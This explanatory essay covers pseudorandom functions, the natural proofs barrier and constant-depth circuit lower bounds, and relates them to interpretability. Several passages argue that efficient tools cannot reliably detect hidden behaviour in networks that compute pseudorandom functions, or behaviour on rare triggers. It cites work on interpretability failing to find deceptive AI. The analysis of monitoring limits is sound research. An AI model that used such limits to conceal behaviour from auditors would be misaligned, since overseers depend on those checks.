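# Pseudorandomness and the limits of interpretability for trained neural networks

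## Pseudorandom functions, property tests and interpretability tools

A computer can evaluate a pseudorandom function quickly with a short secret key, but the outputs look random to anyone without the key. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali formalised the idea in 1984, and cryptographers now use these functions to encrypt messages and authenticate their senders. Interpretability is a younger field whose researchers try to work out how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, partly in the hope of catching behaviour that ordinary testing would miss.

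Pseudorandomness bears on interpretability because a trained network might compute something whose structure no efficient tool can find. Suppose a network reads 20 yes-or-no answers and returns a single yes or no. Its outputs appear to have no pattern, but a short rule with a 128-bit key determines all of them. An auditor with a fast computer wants to know whether there is a rule and, if so, what it is. Complexity theorists know a good deal about the auditor's chances, but they use their own vocabulary to describe them.

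### Functions, tables and circuits

A Boolean function takes a fixed number n of bits and returns one bit. Majority on three bits, for example, returns 1 when at least two of the inputs are 1. A function's truth table lists its outputs for every possible input, in order. For majority, with the inputs ordered from 000 to 111, the truth table is 00010111. A truth table has 2^n entries, so each extra input bit doubles its length.

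A circuit computes a function by wiring together simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT, and its size is the number of gates. The majority of three bits, (a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b)), takes four gates. A circuit can be much smaller than the truth table of the function it computes. For example, the parity of 20 bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, has a truth table with more than a million entries but can be computed with 76 gates.

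This framework applies to neural networks with little adjustment. Theorists often model them as threshold circuits, whose gates compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold. *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) describes these circuits as essentially neural networks with 0/1 inputs and a threshold activation in every neuron. A language model returns much more than one bit, but any yes-or-no question about its output, such as whether it refuses a request, defines a Boolean function of its input.

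An algorithm is "efficient" here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of the length of its input. Adding two n-digit numbers takes roughly n steps, which is polynomial, but trying every n-bit key takes 2^n steps, which is exponential. At n = 128, n^2 is 16,384, while 2^n is about 3.4 × 10^38. An algorithm whose input is the whole truth table of a Boolean function on n bits has 2^n bits to read, so it can take time polynomial in 2^n and still count as efficient.

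### From one-way functions to pseudorandom functions

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm can find any input that f maps to the same value. The usual candidate is multiplication of two large primes, which is fast, while recovering the primes from the product appears to take far longer.

A pseudorandom generator (PRG) stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. For example, a PRG might turn 128 random bits into 256 bits. It can output at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, so its output is statistically far from random, even though no efficient algorithm can detect this.

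A pseudorandom function (PRF) applies the same idea to functions. *Pseudorandom Functions*, a survey by Bogdanov and Rosen, defines it as a family of functions F_s, one for each key s. Anyone who has s and x can compute F_s(x) efficiently, but if s is drawn at random and kept secret, no efficient algorithm can tell F_s from a function R drawn uniformly from all functions with the same inputs and outputs. A single fixed function can't be pseudorandom in this sense, because a test could have that function built in. The survey begins with an early version of the idea from Alan Turing, who had set up a small program on a Manchester computer, using 1000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number.

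The algorithm that tries to tell the two sources apart is a distinguisher. It asks for outputs at inputs of its choice, may let each choice depend on the earlier answers, and ends by accepting or rejecting. Its advantage is the difference between its two acceptance rates:

|Pr[D accepts F_s] − Pr[D accepts R]|

A family is (t, ε)-pseudorandom if every distinguisher of size at most t has advantage at most ε. In the standard asymptotic version, every polynomial-size distinguisher's advantage must shrink faster than one over any polynomial in the key length.

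Parity functions are a good example of a candidate PRF that fails. The key selects a secret, non-empty subset of the 20 input bits, and the function returns the parity of that subset. Exactly half the outputs are ones, so counting ones does not help a distinguisher. But a distinguisher can also query two inputs x and y, and a third input z formed by adding them bit by bit without carrying. For every parity function, adding the outputs at x and y in the same way gives the output at z. For a random function this relation holds half the time, as long as the three inputs are different, so a distinguisher that accepts when it holds has an advantage of 1/2. If the test is repeated on twenty triples that share no inputs, a random function passes all twenty less than one time in a million. A PRF has to pass every efficient test for randomness, and passing one test, or even a hundred, is no evidence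 that a function will pass the rest.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build a pseudorandom function from any pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed. For example, the function can apply the generator to a 128-bit key to get 256 bits. It keeps the left half if the first input bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1. It then applies the generator to that half, uses the second input bit to choose again, and continues this way through the rest of the input. With 20 input bits, this procedure follows one path down a binary tree with 1,048,576 leaves, and the first bit of the leaf it reaches can serve as the output. Each evaluation takes 20 runs of the generator and doesn't require storing the tree.

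Later work showed how to build PRGs from one-way functions. This gives a theorem stated near the start of Bogdanov and Rosen's survey, that pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions exist. The equivalence holds even though the requirement on a PRF seems stronger. A one-way function only has to stop someone from reconstructing a secret in full, whereas a PRF must hide every trace of non-random behaviour.

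### Whether pseudorandom functions exist

Nobody has proved that PRFs exist. Their existence requires at least that P ≠ NP, which says that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of Sudoku, where a finished grid takes seconds to check but may take much longer to find. A proposed PRF key is also easy to check, by testing whether it reproduces the function's recorded outputs. If enough outputs are recorded, a random function almost never has a key that reproduces them. If P equalled NP, a distinguisher could search efficiently for a matching key and accept when it found one.

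P ≠ NP is necessary for secure cryptography, but nobody knows how to prove that it is sufficient. As Aaronson (2026) stresses in *Every call*, hard problems might exist without yielding usable secrets.

In autumn 2026 AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that deciding whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment takes time exponential in the number of variables. They then proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. P versus NP remained open; after both results, Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the odds of P ≠ NP at 96 percent. The refutation does not rule out PRFs in the standard sense, because they only need to resist polynomial-time attacks, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential but still slower than any polynomial. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts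 to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input a computer could hold.

The security of particular ciphers is less certain. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency called for the move to newer encryption to be sped up immediately, after AI companies privately disclosed discoveries that put existing systems at risk. The agency named no algorithms, and Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, found no sign that anyone had yet broken the encryption now in everyday use. It is therefore safer to read "a PRF" below as "some secure PRF, if one exists" than as any cipher now in use, since breaking one candidate would not settle whether others exist.

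### A worked example with 20 bits

In the auditor example, the function takes 20 input bits, so its truth table has 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries. Each entry can be 0 or 1 independently of the rest, so there are 2^1048576 Boolean functions on 20 bits, a number with 315,653 decimal digits. A 128-bit key selects among at most 2^128 of them, a number with 39 digits. The keyed functions therefore make up at most one part in 2^1048448 of the whole, and the statistical distance between a random keyed function and a uniformly random function is almost 1, the maximum.

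An auditor with unlimited time could exploit this by recording the outputs at 148 inputs, trying all 2^128 keys, and accepting if any key reproduces the whole record. A keyed function always passes. For a random function, each key matches with probability 2^-148, so the probability that any key matches is at most 2^128 × 2^-148 = 2^-20, or less than one in a million. The test's advantage is therefore nearly 1. But trying all the keys would take more than ten trillion years, even at a billion billion keys per second.

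So the information is there, and the obvious way to extract it is hopeless. Why should there be no cleverer way?

A tiny sample can represent an enormous population. Suppose a test accepts 30 percent of all functions on 20 bits. If someone draws 2^128 functions at random, the test will accept very nearly 30 percent of those too, for the same reason that a poll of a few thousand voters can track a country of many millions. The accuracy depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on its share of the whole. There are also few enough small tests that one sample can closely match the full set on all of them at once. Bogdanov and Rosen make the general point that a family chosen at random from among all functions is, with overwhelming probability, indistinguishable from the full set. Such a family is useless in practice, however, because almost none of its members has a small circuit. We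 therefore have to assume that some families are both easy to compute and as representative as a random sample, which is what it means for a PRF to exist.

More data may not help the auditor, even though a million bits is a small file and an auditor could read the entire table. Some definitions of a PRF cover distinguishers that read the whole table. In *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026), for example, the distinguishers are circuits that take all 2^n entries as input. Razborov and Rudich (1999) used such distinguishers in *Natural Proofs* for the barrier theorem that motivates this subject. The theorem says that secure PRFs rule out any efficient and broadly applicable test that separates functions with small circuits from random ones.

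### Interpretability tools as algorithms

Applying these ideas to interpretability requires a general definition of a tool. Here, a tool is an algorithm that takes a network, or just its inputs and outputs, and returns a claim about the network, such as "the output depends only on the first five bits" or "this neuron responds to French text". A property test is the simplest case, since it returns only yes or no.

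Any such tool can serve as a distinguisher that accepts an unknown function when the tool reports a rule. If the tool reports a rule for 90 percent of the keys of some family and for 10 percent of random functions, its advantage is 0.8 and the family is not pseudorandom. Therefore, no efficient tool that works only from inputs and outputs can report a rule for a secure PRF noticeably more often than for a random function. This limit applies even to tools that do not have to recover the key or predict any new output.

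The tools in actual use look inside the network, at its activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it processes an input. Three kinds come up most often:

- A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that a researcher trains to read some chosen fact off the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry matches a recognisable concept.
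- Circuit analysis traces which internal components combine to produce a behaviour, and checks the account by disabling or altering them. (These "circuits" are parts of a trained network and should not be confused with the circuits of complexity theory.)

Circuit analysis is slow even in favourable conditions. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models in which most connections are zero. The researchers found small circuits for the models' tasks and used mean ablation, which replaces a component's activity with its average, to confirm that these circuits carried out the model's computation. They then interpreted circuits by hand for three tasks across two models, chosen because they looked simple, which took about a researcher-day per circuit. The paper cautions that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability.

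### Two kinds of access

Black-box access means seeing only a network's inputs and outputs, whereas white-box access means seeing its architecture and all its weights. Someone with the weights can normally also run the network and record its activations, which most interpretability methods rely on. But *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies a language model that receives another network's weights as text and cannot run that network.

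The definition of a PRF covers only black-box access, and Bogdanov and Rosen state explicitly that the key must stay secret from the distinguisher. If a network computes F_s, its weights contain the key in some form, which may be easy to read or thoroughly scrambled. Seeing the network also makes it trivial to distinguish F_s from a random function, because a random function on 20 bits almost certainly has no small network. But an auditor already knows that a rule exists and wants to learn what it is or what it will do. Whether the weights make that feasible is a separate question with a less clear answer.

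### "Anything" and "everything"

Efficient interpretability tools can reveal useful information about some networks. The parity test above exposes a hidden rule with a few queries. The work on sparse models produced an explanation and also revealed a weakness, which was that the model lost track of the right answer on longer lists. An attack using this weakness also worked on ordinary dense models of similar capability.

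The other claim is that every efficient tool misses real structure in some networks. Where networks can compute secure PRFs, this is true of black-box tools, and each tool fails for nearly all keys. Such networks could be built, but the claim doesn't establish how often training produces them.

Safety arguments tend to need something between the two. An auditor who wants to certify that a network has no hidden harmful behaviour can tolerate a tool that misses many other things, as long as it detects that behaviour. Nanda, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, doubts that current research paradigms will yield highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise", but still considers interpretability a valuable tool that deserves investment. These views are compatible because a method can be useful for what it finds even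 if finding nothing proves very little.

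## The natural proofs theorem and how it is proved

The argument that efficient black-box tools must miss structure came out of a stalled research programme in complexity theory. Any problem that can be solved in polynomial time has polynomial-size circuits, one for each input length, so proving that some problem in NP has no such circuits would prove P ≠ NP. Many researchers tried to do this in the 1980s. Baker, Gill and Solovay had already shown that an argument cannot settle P versus NP if it still works when every algorithm has free use of the same extra subroutine, because P and NP are equal with some subroutines and different with others. This was an obstacle for older methods, but arguments about the gates of a circuit avoid it.

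They led to strong lower bounds (proofs that a function needs at least a certain number of gates), but only for restricted kinds of circuit. In June 2026, *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* still gave 5n gates as the best known lower bound for unrestricted circuits.

This is odd, because almost all functions need large circuits. In a circuit with 20 inputs and 10,000 gates, each gate has one of three types and takes at most two inputs from 10,020 possible places. There are at most (3 × 10,020^2)^10,000 such circuits, or about 2^281,662, but there are 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 inputs. Fewer than one function in 2^766,000 therefore has a circuit that small. But the count doesn't identify any particular function that lacks one, and a proof of P ≠ NP has to do so for a particular problem in NP. Razborov and Rudich wanted to know why this step was so hard.

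### Constructivity, largeness and usefulness

Razborov and Rudich noticed that the successful proofs had a common structure. To show that a function g has no small circuit, the prover defines a measure of how irregular a function's values are, shows that functions computed by small circuits all score low on it, and then shows that g scores high. Scoring high is a property of a function's truth table, and in the proofs they examined, this property met three conditions, sometimes after some adjustment. C_n denotes the set of functions on n bits that have the property.

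- Constructivity: an algorithm can decide from a truth table whether the function is in C_n, in time 2^O(n). The notation O(n) stands for at most a constant times n, so this is time polynomial in the length of the table.
- Largeness: C_n contains at least a 2^-O(n) share of all functions on n bits.
- Usefulness: functions in C_n have no polynomial-size circuits. For every exponent c, once n is large enough, every function in C_n needs more than n^c gates.

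A property that meets all three conditions is a natural property. The conditions are loose. At n = 20, a test that runs in time quadratic in the table's length takes about 1.1 trillion steps and still counts as constructive, and a property that one random function in a million has still counts as large. The property in the original proof may be hard to test, as long as it contains a smaller one that is constructive and large.

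Why would a proof about one function involve a property that so many functions share? Razborov and Rudich showed that this is unavoidable for a common type of measure. Suppose a measure μ is at most 1 on single input bits and their negations, and suppose that combining two functions with AND or OR gives a value no greater than the sum of theirs. Any such μ gives a lower bound on the size of a formula, which is a circuit that never reuses an intermediate result. Now take a function f with μ(f) = t and any other function g. Writing ⊕ for exclusive or, f equals

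(g AND (NOT g ⊕ f)) OR (NOT g AND (g ⊕ f)).

If g is uniformly random, each of the four functions in this expression is individually uniformly random too. If more than three quarters of all functions had a value below t/4, then for some choice of g all four would have values below t/4, and f's value, which is at most their sum, would be below t. So at least a quarter of all functions have a value of t/4 or more, which means a measure of this type can't assign a high value to one hard function alone.

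The evidence for constructivity is weaker. Razborov and Rudich had no comparable theorem and argued from experience that the properties combinatorialists work with nearly always have tests that run in time 2^O(n).

### From a property test to a broken generator

The main theorem is that natural properties do not exist if strong enough pseudorandom generators do. The proof uses a natural property to construct an attack on any generator G that stretches k bits to 2k.

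1. Build the tree-shaped PRF of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali from G, with a k-bit key and n-bit inputs. Set n = k^ε for some small ε.
2. Evaluating a keyed function takes n runs of G, so it has a circuit of size polynomial in k. Since k = n^(1/ε), that size is also polynomial in n. By usefulness, the property test rejects every keyed function once n is large enough.
3. By largeness, the test accepts a random function with probability at least 2^-O(n). The test is therefore a distinguisher for the PRF, with an advantage of at least 2^-O(n).
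4. Convert this distinguisher into one for G itself.

The conversion changes a random function into a keyed one in small steps. For 20 input bits, it starts with a tree whose 1,048,576 leaves hold independent random strings. The first bits of these strings form the truth table of a random function. The conversion then goes through the 1,048,575 internal nodes from the bottom up. At each node, it applies G to a fresh random seed and replaces the strings at the node's two children with the two halves of the output. After the last node, a single seed at the root determines the whole table, which is now the table of a keyed function.

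Suppose the test accepts half of all random functions and no keyed ones. Its acceptance rate falls from 1/2 to 0 over these steps, so at some step it falls by at least 1 in 2.1 million. That step only replaced two random strings with an output of G. An attacker trying to tell whether a pair of strings came from G can put the pair in the same place, fill in the rest of the tree as at that step, and run the test. The attacker's advantage equals the drop in the acceptance rate at that step.

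In general the advantage is still 2^-O(n), and a circuit of size 2^O(n) can carry out the attack. The hardness of G is the smallest S for which some circuit of size at most S has an advantage of at least 1/S. The attack shows that this hardness is at most 2^O(k^ε) for every ε > 0. So if any generator has hardness 2^(k^δ) for some fixed δ > 0, no natural property exists.

Razborov and Rudich called natural proofs "almost self-defeating", because a natural proof that hard problems exist would provide an algorithm for solving problems that people believe are hard. They also showed, without any assumption, that no natural proof can establish that the discrete logarithm problem requires exponential-size circuits. This is the problem of finding the exponent that takes one given number to another in arithmetic modulo a prime. If it does require circuits that large, a standard generator built from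 it is secure enough to defeat every natural property.

### Why the generator must be subexponentially hard

The usual definition of a PRG requires security only against polynomial-time attacks. The theorem requires security against attacks that run for longer, because the property test reads the whole truth table, which takes 2^n steps.

If the input length n were equal to k, a distinguisher with time to read the table could also try all 2^k keys, which would break any generator. If n were instead a constant multiple of log k, the table would be only polynomially long in k, so ordinary security would be enough. But a circuit of size polynomial in k would then have size exponential in n, and usefulness places no restriction on functions with circuits that large.

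Setting n = k^ε avoids both problems. For example, a 10,000-bit key with ε = 1/2 gives 100-bit inputs and a table of length 2^100. A test whose running time is the cube of the table's length then takes 2^300 steps. This is far fewer than the 2^10,000 possible keys, but far more than a low-degree polynomial in the key length, such as 10,000^3, which is about 2^40. The generator has to withstand attacks with running times in this middle range, which cryptographers call subexponential.

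Razborov and Rudich thought this plausible because the known algorithms for factoring are slow enough. They also reported a belief that the discrete-logarithm generator has hardness of about 2^(k^(1/3)). The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not by itself undermine this stronger assumption. A running time of 2^(k/log k), for example, is less than exponential but still far above 2^(k^δ) for any δ below 1.

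### The theorem as a limit on structure detectors

The complement of a natural property is more convenient for an auditor. Suppose a structure detector reads a function's truth table and decides in time 2^O(n) whether to flag the function as structured. Suppose also that it flags every function with a small circuit but few random functions. Being left unflagged would then be a natural property, so no such detector exists if subexponentially hard generators exist.

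A detector that flagged every small-circuit function would break the generator even with a high rate of false alarms. The proof only requires it to leave a 2^-O(n) fraction of random functions unflagged, so it could flag 99.99 percent of random functions.

An ideal detector would solve the minimum circuit size problem, which is to decide whether the function with a given truth table has a circuit below a given size. Checking a proposed circuit against the table takes polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. Researchers commonly conjecture that it is NP-hard, but *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* notes that they have shown this only in restricted cases or under further assumptions. An efficient algorithm for the problem would break every candidate PRF.

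The proof applies the test only to the keyed functions of a PRF. It therefore gives no reason to expect the test to fail on simpler functions such as parities, and it does not cover detectors that also read a network's weights.

The theorem also describes what happens as n grows, and at 20 bits circuit size is of little use to a detector. Every function on n bits has a circuit of about 2^n/n gates, which is only about 52,000 for 20 bits. A keyed function that makes 20 runs of a generator built from a modern cipher could well need more than that. At 100 bits the formula gives about 10^28 gates, while the keyed function's circuit is only five times larger than it was at 20 bits.

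### Circuits that detectors can recognise

Structure detectors do exist for weaker kinds of circuit. The standard example is AC0, the class of constant-depth circuits. Their AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs, but the number of layers stays fixed as n grows.

One way to recognise the functions they compute is Fourier analysis. Write each bit as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1. Any Boolean function is then a weighted sum of parity functions, one for each subset of the input bits, and the weight on a subset measures how closely the function agrees with the parity of that subset. The squares of these weights always add up to 1. Majority on three bits, for example, is

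(x1 + x2 + x3 − x1·x2·x3) / 2,

so three quarters of its squared weight is on single bits and one quarter is on the parity of all three. The number of bits in a subset is its degree.

Linial, Mansour and Nisan showed that a function with a polynomial-size constant-depth circuit has nearly all its squared weight on subsets whose size is at most a fixed power of log n. A random function spreads its squared weight almost evenly over all subsets. On 20 bits, 21,700 of the 1,048,576 subsets have five bits or fewer, so a random function has about 2 percent of its squared weight on them. A detector can compute all the weights of a 20-bit function with about 21 million additions and flag any function whose squared weight is concentrated on small subsets.

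Razborov and Rudich describe another test, which comes from earlier proofs that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can't compute parity. Any function with such a circuit becomes constant when enough of its input bits are fixed in the right way, but parity doesn't become constant while any bit is free. The test tries every way of fixing a suitable number of bits and accepts the function if none of them makes it constant. For 20 bits with 10 left free, there are about 189 million cases to try, and a random function is constant in a given case with probability 2^-1023, so it almost certainly passes.

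A third test applies to two-layer threshold circuits with small weights, which resemble shallow neural networks. The test arranges the truth table as a square matrix, where the first half of the input bits indexes the rows and the second half indexes the columns. If the rows are nearly orthogonal to one another, as in a random matrix, then no small circuit of this kind computes the function.

These detectors fail on richer circuits, sometimes even when the circuits compute very simple functions. The parity of 20 bits has all its Fourier weight at degree 20, so the Fourier detector doesn't flag it, even though 76 gates are enough to compute it. Missing parity is correct for a test of constant-depth structure, but it would be a serious failure in a general test of structure. It also fits the theorem that a class of circuits for which a natural property exists is too weak to compute strong pseudorandom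 generators.

### From detecting structure to learning the function

A working detector can also be used to predict the function. Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues proved in *Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs* (2016) that a natural property against a sufficiently powerful class of circuits yields a learning algorithm for the same class. The algorithm queries an unknown function f at inputs it chooses and produces a circuit that agrees with f on most inputs.

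The learner builds a pseudorandom generator that is bound to fail. It uses a construction by Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson that turns a function f into a generator. Each output bit is the value of f on a subset of the seed's bits, with little overlap between the subsets. If f is hard to compute, the output looks random. The learner applies this construction to a function that has a small circuit, so for any seed, the output string is the truth table of another function with a small circuit. The natural property rejects all these strings but accepts a noticeable share of random strings, which makes it a distinguisher for the generator.

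Nisan and Wigderson's security proof includes a procedure that uses a distinguisher and some queries to f to build a small circuit, but this circuit predicts f only a little more reliably than a coin flip would. The learner therefore begins by encoding f as a second function, chosen so that a circuit that predicts the second function slightly better than chance can be converted into one that predicts f with high accuracy.

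Carmosino and colleagues applied this to constant-depth circuits that also have gates for counting modulo a prime p. Their learning algorithm, the first for this class, runs in time n^polylog(n), a little more than polynomial, and its error rate is at most one over a polynomial in n. Learning polynomial-size circuits in polynomial time by this method would require a stronger property, one that rejects every function with a circuit of up to exponential size.

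They also showed that an algorithm for the minimum circuit size problem could be used to find circuits, even though it only answers yes or no about circuit size. If a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for the problem existed, anyone able to query a function with a circuit of size s could find a circuit of size polynomial in s that computes the function on nearly all inputs.

This would let an auditor predict a function's outputs, but not necessarily explain how the network produces them, because the learned circuit's structure may be unrelated to the original's. The accuracy guarantee is also an average over uniformly random inputs, so if a function misbehaves on one rare trigger, the learned circuit could differ from it on that trigger.

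### A barrier that needs no assumption

Razborov and Rudich's main theorem depends on generators that nobody has proved to exist. For weaker tests, no unproven assumption is needed, because there are generators that provably fool constant-depth circuits. Razborov and Rudich already proved one such result, about constant-depth tests and circuits with parity gates.

In June 2026, *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* gave another barrier for plain constant-depth circuits. The test here is itself a constant-depth circuit, of size polynomial in 2^n, that takes the whole truth table as input. No natural property with a test of this kind can show that a function requires depth-d circuits of size 2^(n^ε) unless ε is less than 7/(d − 5). At depth 20, for example, such a property can't prove a bound of 2^(n^(7/15)). The best bound known at that depth, which Johan Håstad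 proved for parity, has an exponent of about n^(1/19). The barrier therefore leaves room for a limited improvement on Håstad's bound.

The proof follows the same plan as the conditional theorem. It constructs a family of functions with depth-d circuits of size 2^(n^O(1/d)) whose truth tables no constant-depth test can distinguish from random ones. The main difficulty was adapting an existing generator so that a small, shallow circuit could compute any single bit of its long output. The generator's security depends on the switching lemma, Håstad's tool for proving lower bounds, so the lemma helps establish the limits of the method it supports. The paper also surveys more recent lower bounds against constant-depth circuits and finds that most rely on constant-depth tests.

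This result doesn't depend on an unproven cryptographic assumption, but it covers far fewer tools. A constant-depth circuit of this kind can't even compute the parity of its inputs, and an auditor's software has no such restriction.

### Which proofs escape

The theorem does not apply to a proof whose property fails constructivity or largeness. For example, the counting argument about 10,000-gate circuits uses the property "has no small circuit", which is large and useful but has no efficient test if strong generators exist. Razborov and Rudich left open whether counting, or the related technique of diagonalization, could prove strong lower bounds. Diagonalization constructs a problem that differs from every algorithm in some class on at least one input.

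Lower bounds for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates, fall outside the framework for another reason. The properties used in their proofs are easy to test, but Razborov and Rudich knew of no workable definition of a random monotone function, so largeness had no clear meaning.

The best-known way around the natural proofs barrier is Ryan Williams's method, which obtains lower bounds from algorithms. Suppose an algorithm can decide whether a circuit from some class ever outputs 1 somewhat faster than by trying all 2^n inputs. Suppose also that every problem in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, has small circuits from that class. A machine could then guess a small circuit that encodes a solution to such a problem and use the fast algorithm to check it. That would solve some problems faster than a theorem proved by diagonalization allows, so some problem in NEXP must have no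 small circuits from that class.

This method gives up largeness, because the argument depends on a specially constructed problem and none of it carries over to a random function. Williams later proved that lower bounds for NEXP always yield a property that is both constructive and useful, so when the class contains secure PRFs, that property cannot also be large.

Williams's approach has produced results, but they are far from proving P ≠ NP. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) uses the connection between satisfiability algorithms and lower bounds to prove the first lower bound above linear for E^NP, a class of problems solvable in exponential time with help from an NP solver. The bound is n√(log n) gates, up to a constant factor, at infinitely many input lengths. For a million input bits, the factor √(log n) is about 4.5.

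The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the field has no good approach to P versus NP. A proof that P ≠ NP would have to show, among other things, that no set of neural network weights can solve a problem such as finding a large group of mutual friends in a social network.

### The algebraic barrier and VP versus VNP

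Algebraic circuits compute polynomials with addition and multiplication gates. The class VP contains the families of polynomials of polynomial degree that have polynomial-size algebraic circuits. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. The permanent of a matrix is its determinant with every minus sign in the expansion changed to a plus. For the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is in VP. Except in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the permanent is in VP only if VP = VNP.

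A natural property for polynomials would be a small algebraic circuit that takes a polynomial's coefficients as input. It would return zero for every polynomial with a small circuit and a non-zero value for at least one other polynomial. Largeness then follows automatically, because the circuit computes a non-zero polynomial in those coefficients, and a non-zero polynomial is non-zero at almost every point.

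Ruling out such tests would require easily computed polynomials whose coefficients no small algebraic circuit can distinguish from generic ones. The tree construction typically doesn't produce polynomials of low degree, because it applies a generator n times in succession and each application multiplies the degree. No standard cryptographic assumption is known to yield a suitable family, which is why *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* describes the algebraic barrier as "less certain" than the Boolean one.

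Lower bounds in algebraic complexity had also advanced further. By October 2026, *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) could cite proofs that constant-depth algebraic circuits of polynomial size cannot compute the permanent. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which means that algebraic circuits of polynomial size cannot compute the permanent, whatever their depth. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs algebraic circuits of size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), where Ω(x) means at least a positive constant times x. OpenAI's proof gives a bound of the same form, with the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than every polynomial in n but are far below the size of the best known circuits, which have about 2^n gates.

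According to Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's argument uses matrix rank in one case and diagonalization in the other. Rank is a typical source of natural properties, since it is easy to compute and random matrices have high rank. But high rank doesn't always mean a large circuit. Zhou (2026) gives an example in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*. For a fixed m, multiplying together m separate inner products of n-dimensional vectors takes a number of operations proportional to n, but the array of coefficients has rank n^m.

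The day after the proofs appeared, Aaronson wrote that diagonalization "should" let them evade the natural proofs barrier, but he stressed how little of them he had understood so far. If he is right, the proofs neither refute nor confirm the algebraic barrier. Refuting it would take an efficient test on coefficients that returns zero for every polynomial in VP, and neither Aaronson nor Fortnow reports one. To confirm it, someone would need pseudorandom polynomials, which a proof that the permanent is hard doesn't automatically supply.

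The Boolean barrier is unaffected in any case. Fortnow points out that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones, and that VP ≠ VNP does not imply even the corresponding statement about Boolean circuits. As an example, he notes that deciding whether a two-layer circuit of AND and OR gates ever outputs 1 is NP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in NP. In contrast, evaluating an algebraic circuit in VP at random points is enough to decide whether it computes a nonzero polynomial.

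## Which neural networks can compute pseudorandom functions

The natural proofs theorem only restricts tests for classes of circuits that contain pseudorandom functions (PRFs). Deep neural networks are such a class if any PRFs exist. Most modern networks use the ReLU activation, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For two bits a and b, ReLU(a + b − 1) is a AND b, and 1 − a is NOT a, so a network can copy any circuit gate by gate. But the copy may need many layers. In the tree-shaped PRF, each run of the generator needs output from the one before. Real networks have a fixed number of layers, so it matters whether a few layers are enough to compute a PRF.

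### The Naor-Reingold function

In 1997 Moni Naor and Omer Reingold described a PRF that a computer can evaluate mostly in parallel. It uses two public primes p and q, where q divides p − 1, and a public number g whose powers modulo p repeat with period q. The key is a list of numbers a0, a1, ..., an between 1 and q − 1. On an input x of n bits, the function is

F(x) = g^(a0 × the product of every ai with xi = 1) mod p.

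For example, take p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2, with the key a0 = 3, a1 = 2, a2 = 5 and a3 = 7. The input 101 selects a1 and a3, so the exponent is 3 × 2 × 7 = 42. This leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11. Then 2^9 = 512, which leaves 6 when divided by 23. The full table is:

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 8 | 12 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

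The outputs do have a pattern. Modulo 23, the output at 100 is 8^2 = 18, the output at 001 is 8^7 = 12, and the output at 101 is 8^(2·7) = 6. An attacker who has seen 8, 18 and 12 must solve the Diffie-Hellman problem to predict the 6, because the exponents 2 and 7 are hidden. Here the attacker can solve it by trying at most eleven exponents, but nobody has published a feasible method for primes thousands of bits long.

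A PRF has to meet a stricter standard, because the fourth number must also look like a random power to anyone who has seen the other three. The assumption that it does is called the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption. Naor and Reingold proved that any efficient algorithm for distinguishing their function from a random one would violate this assumption. The function's outputs are numbers modulo p, and hashing each one down to a single bit gives a Boolean function.

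### Four layers of threshold gates

Each input bit in this function only decides whether one fixed factor enters a product. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) sketches the standard way to compute such a product in a constant number of layers. Each bit selects one of two precomputed logarithms, the circuit adds all the logarithms at once, and a truncated series turns the sum back into a product. The final power is also a product of fixed factors. In the example, 2^9 is 2^8 × 2^1. Modulo 23, these factors are 3 and 2, and their product is 6. Threshold gates suit this method because each one computes a weighted sum.

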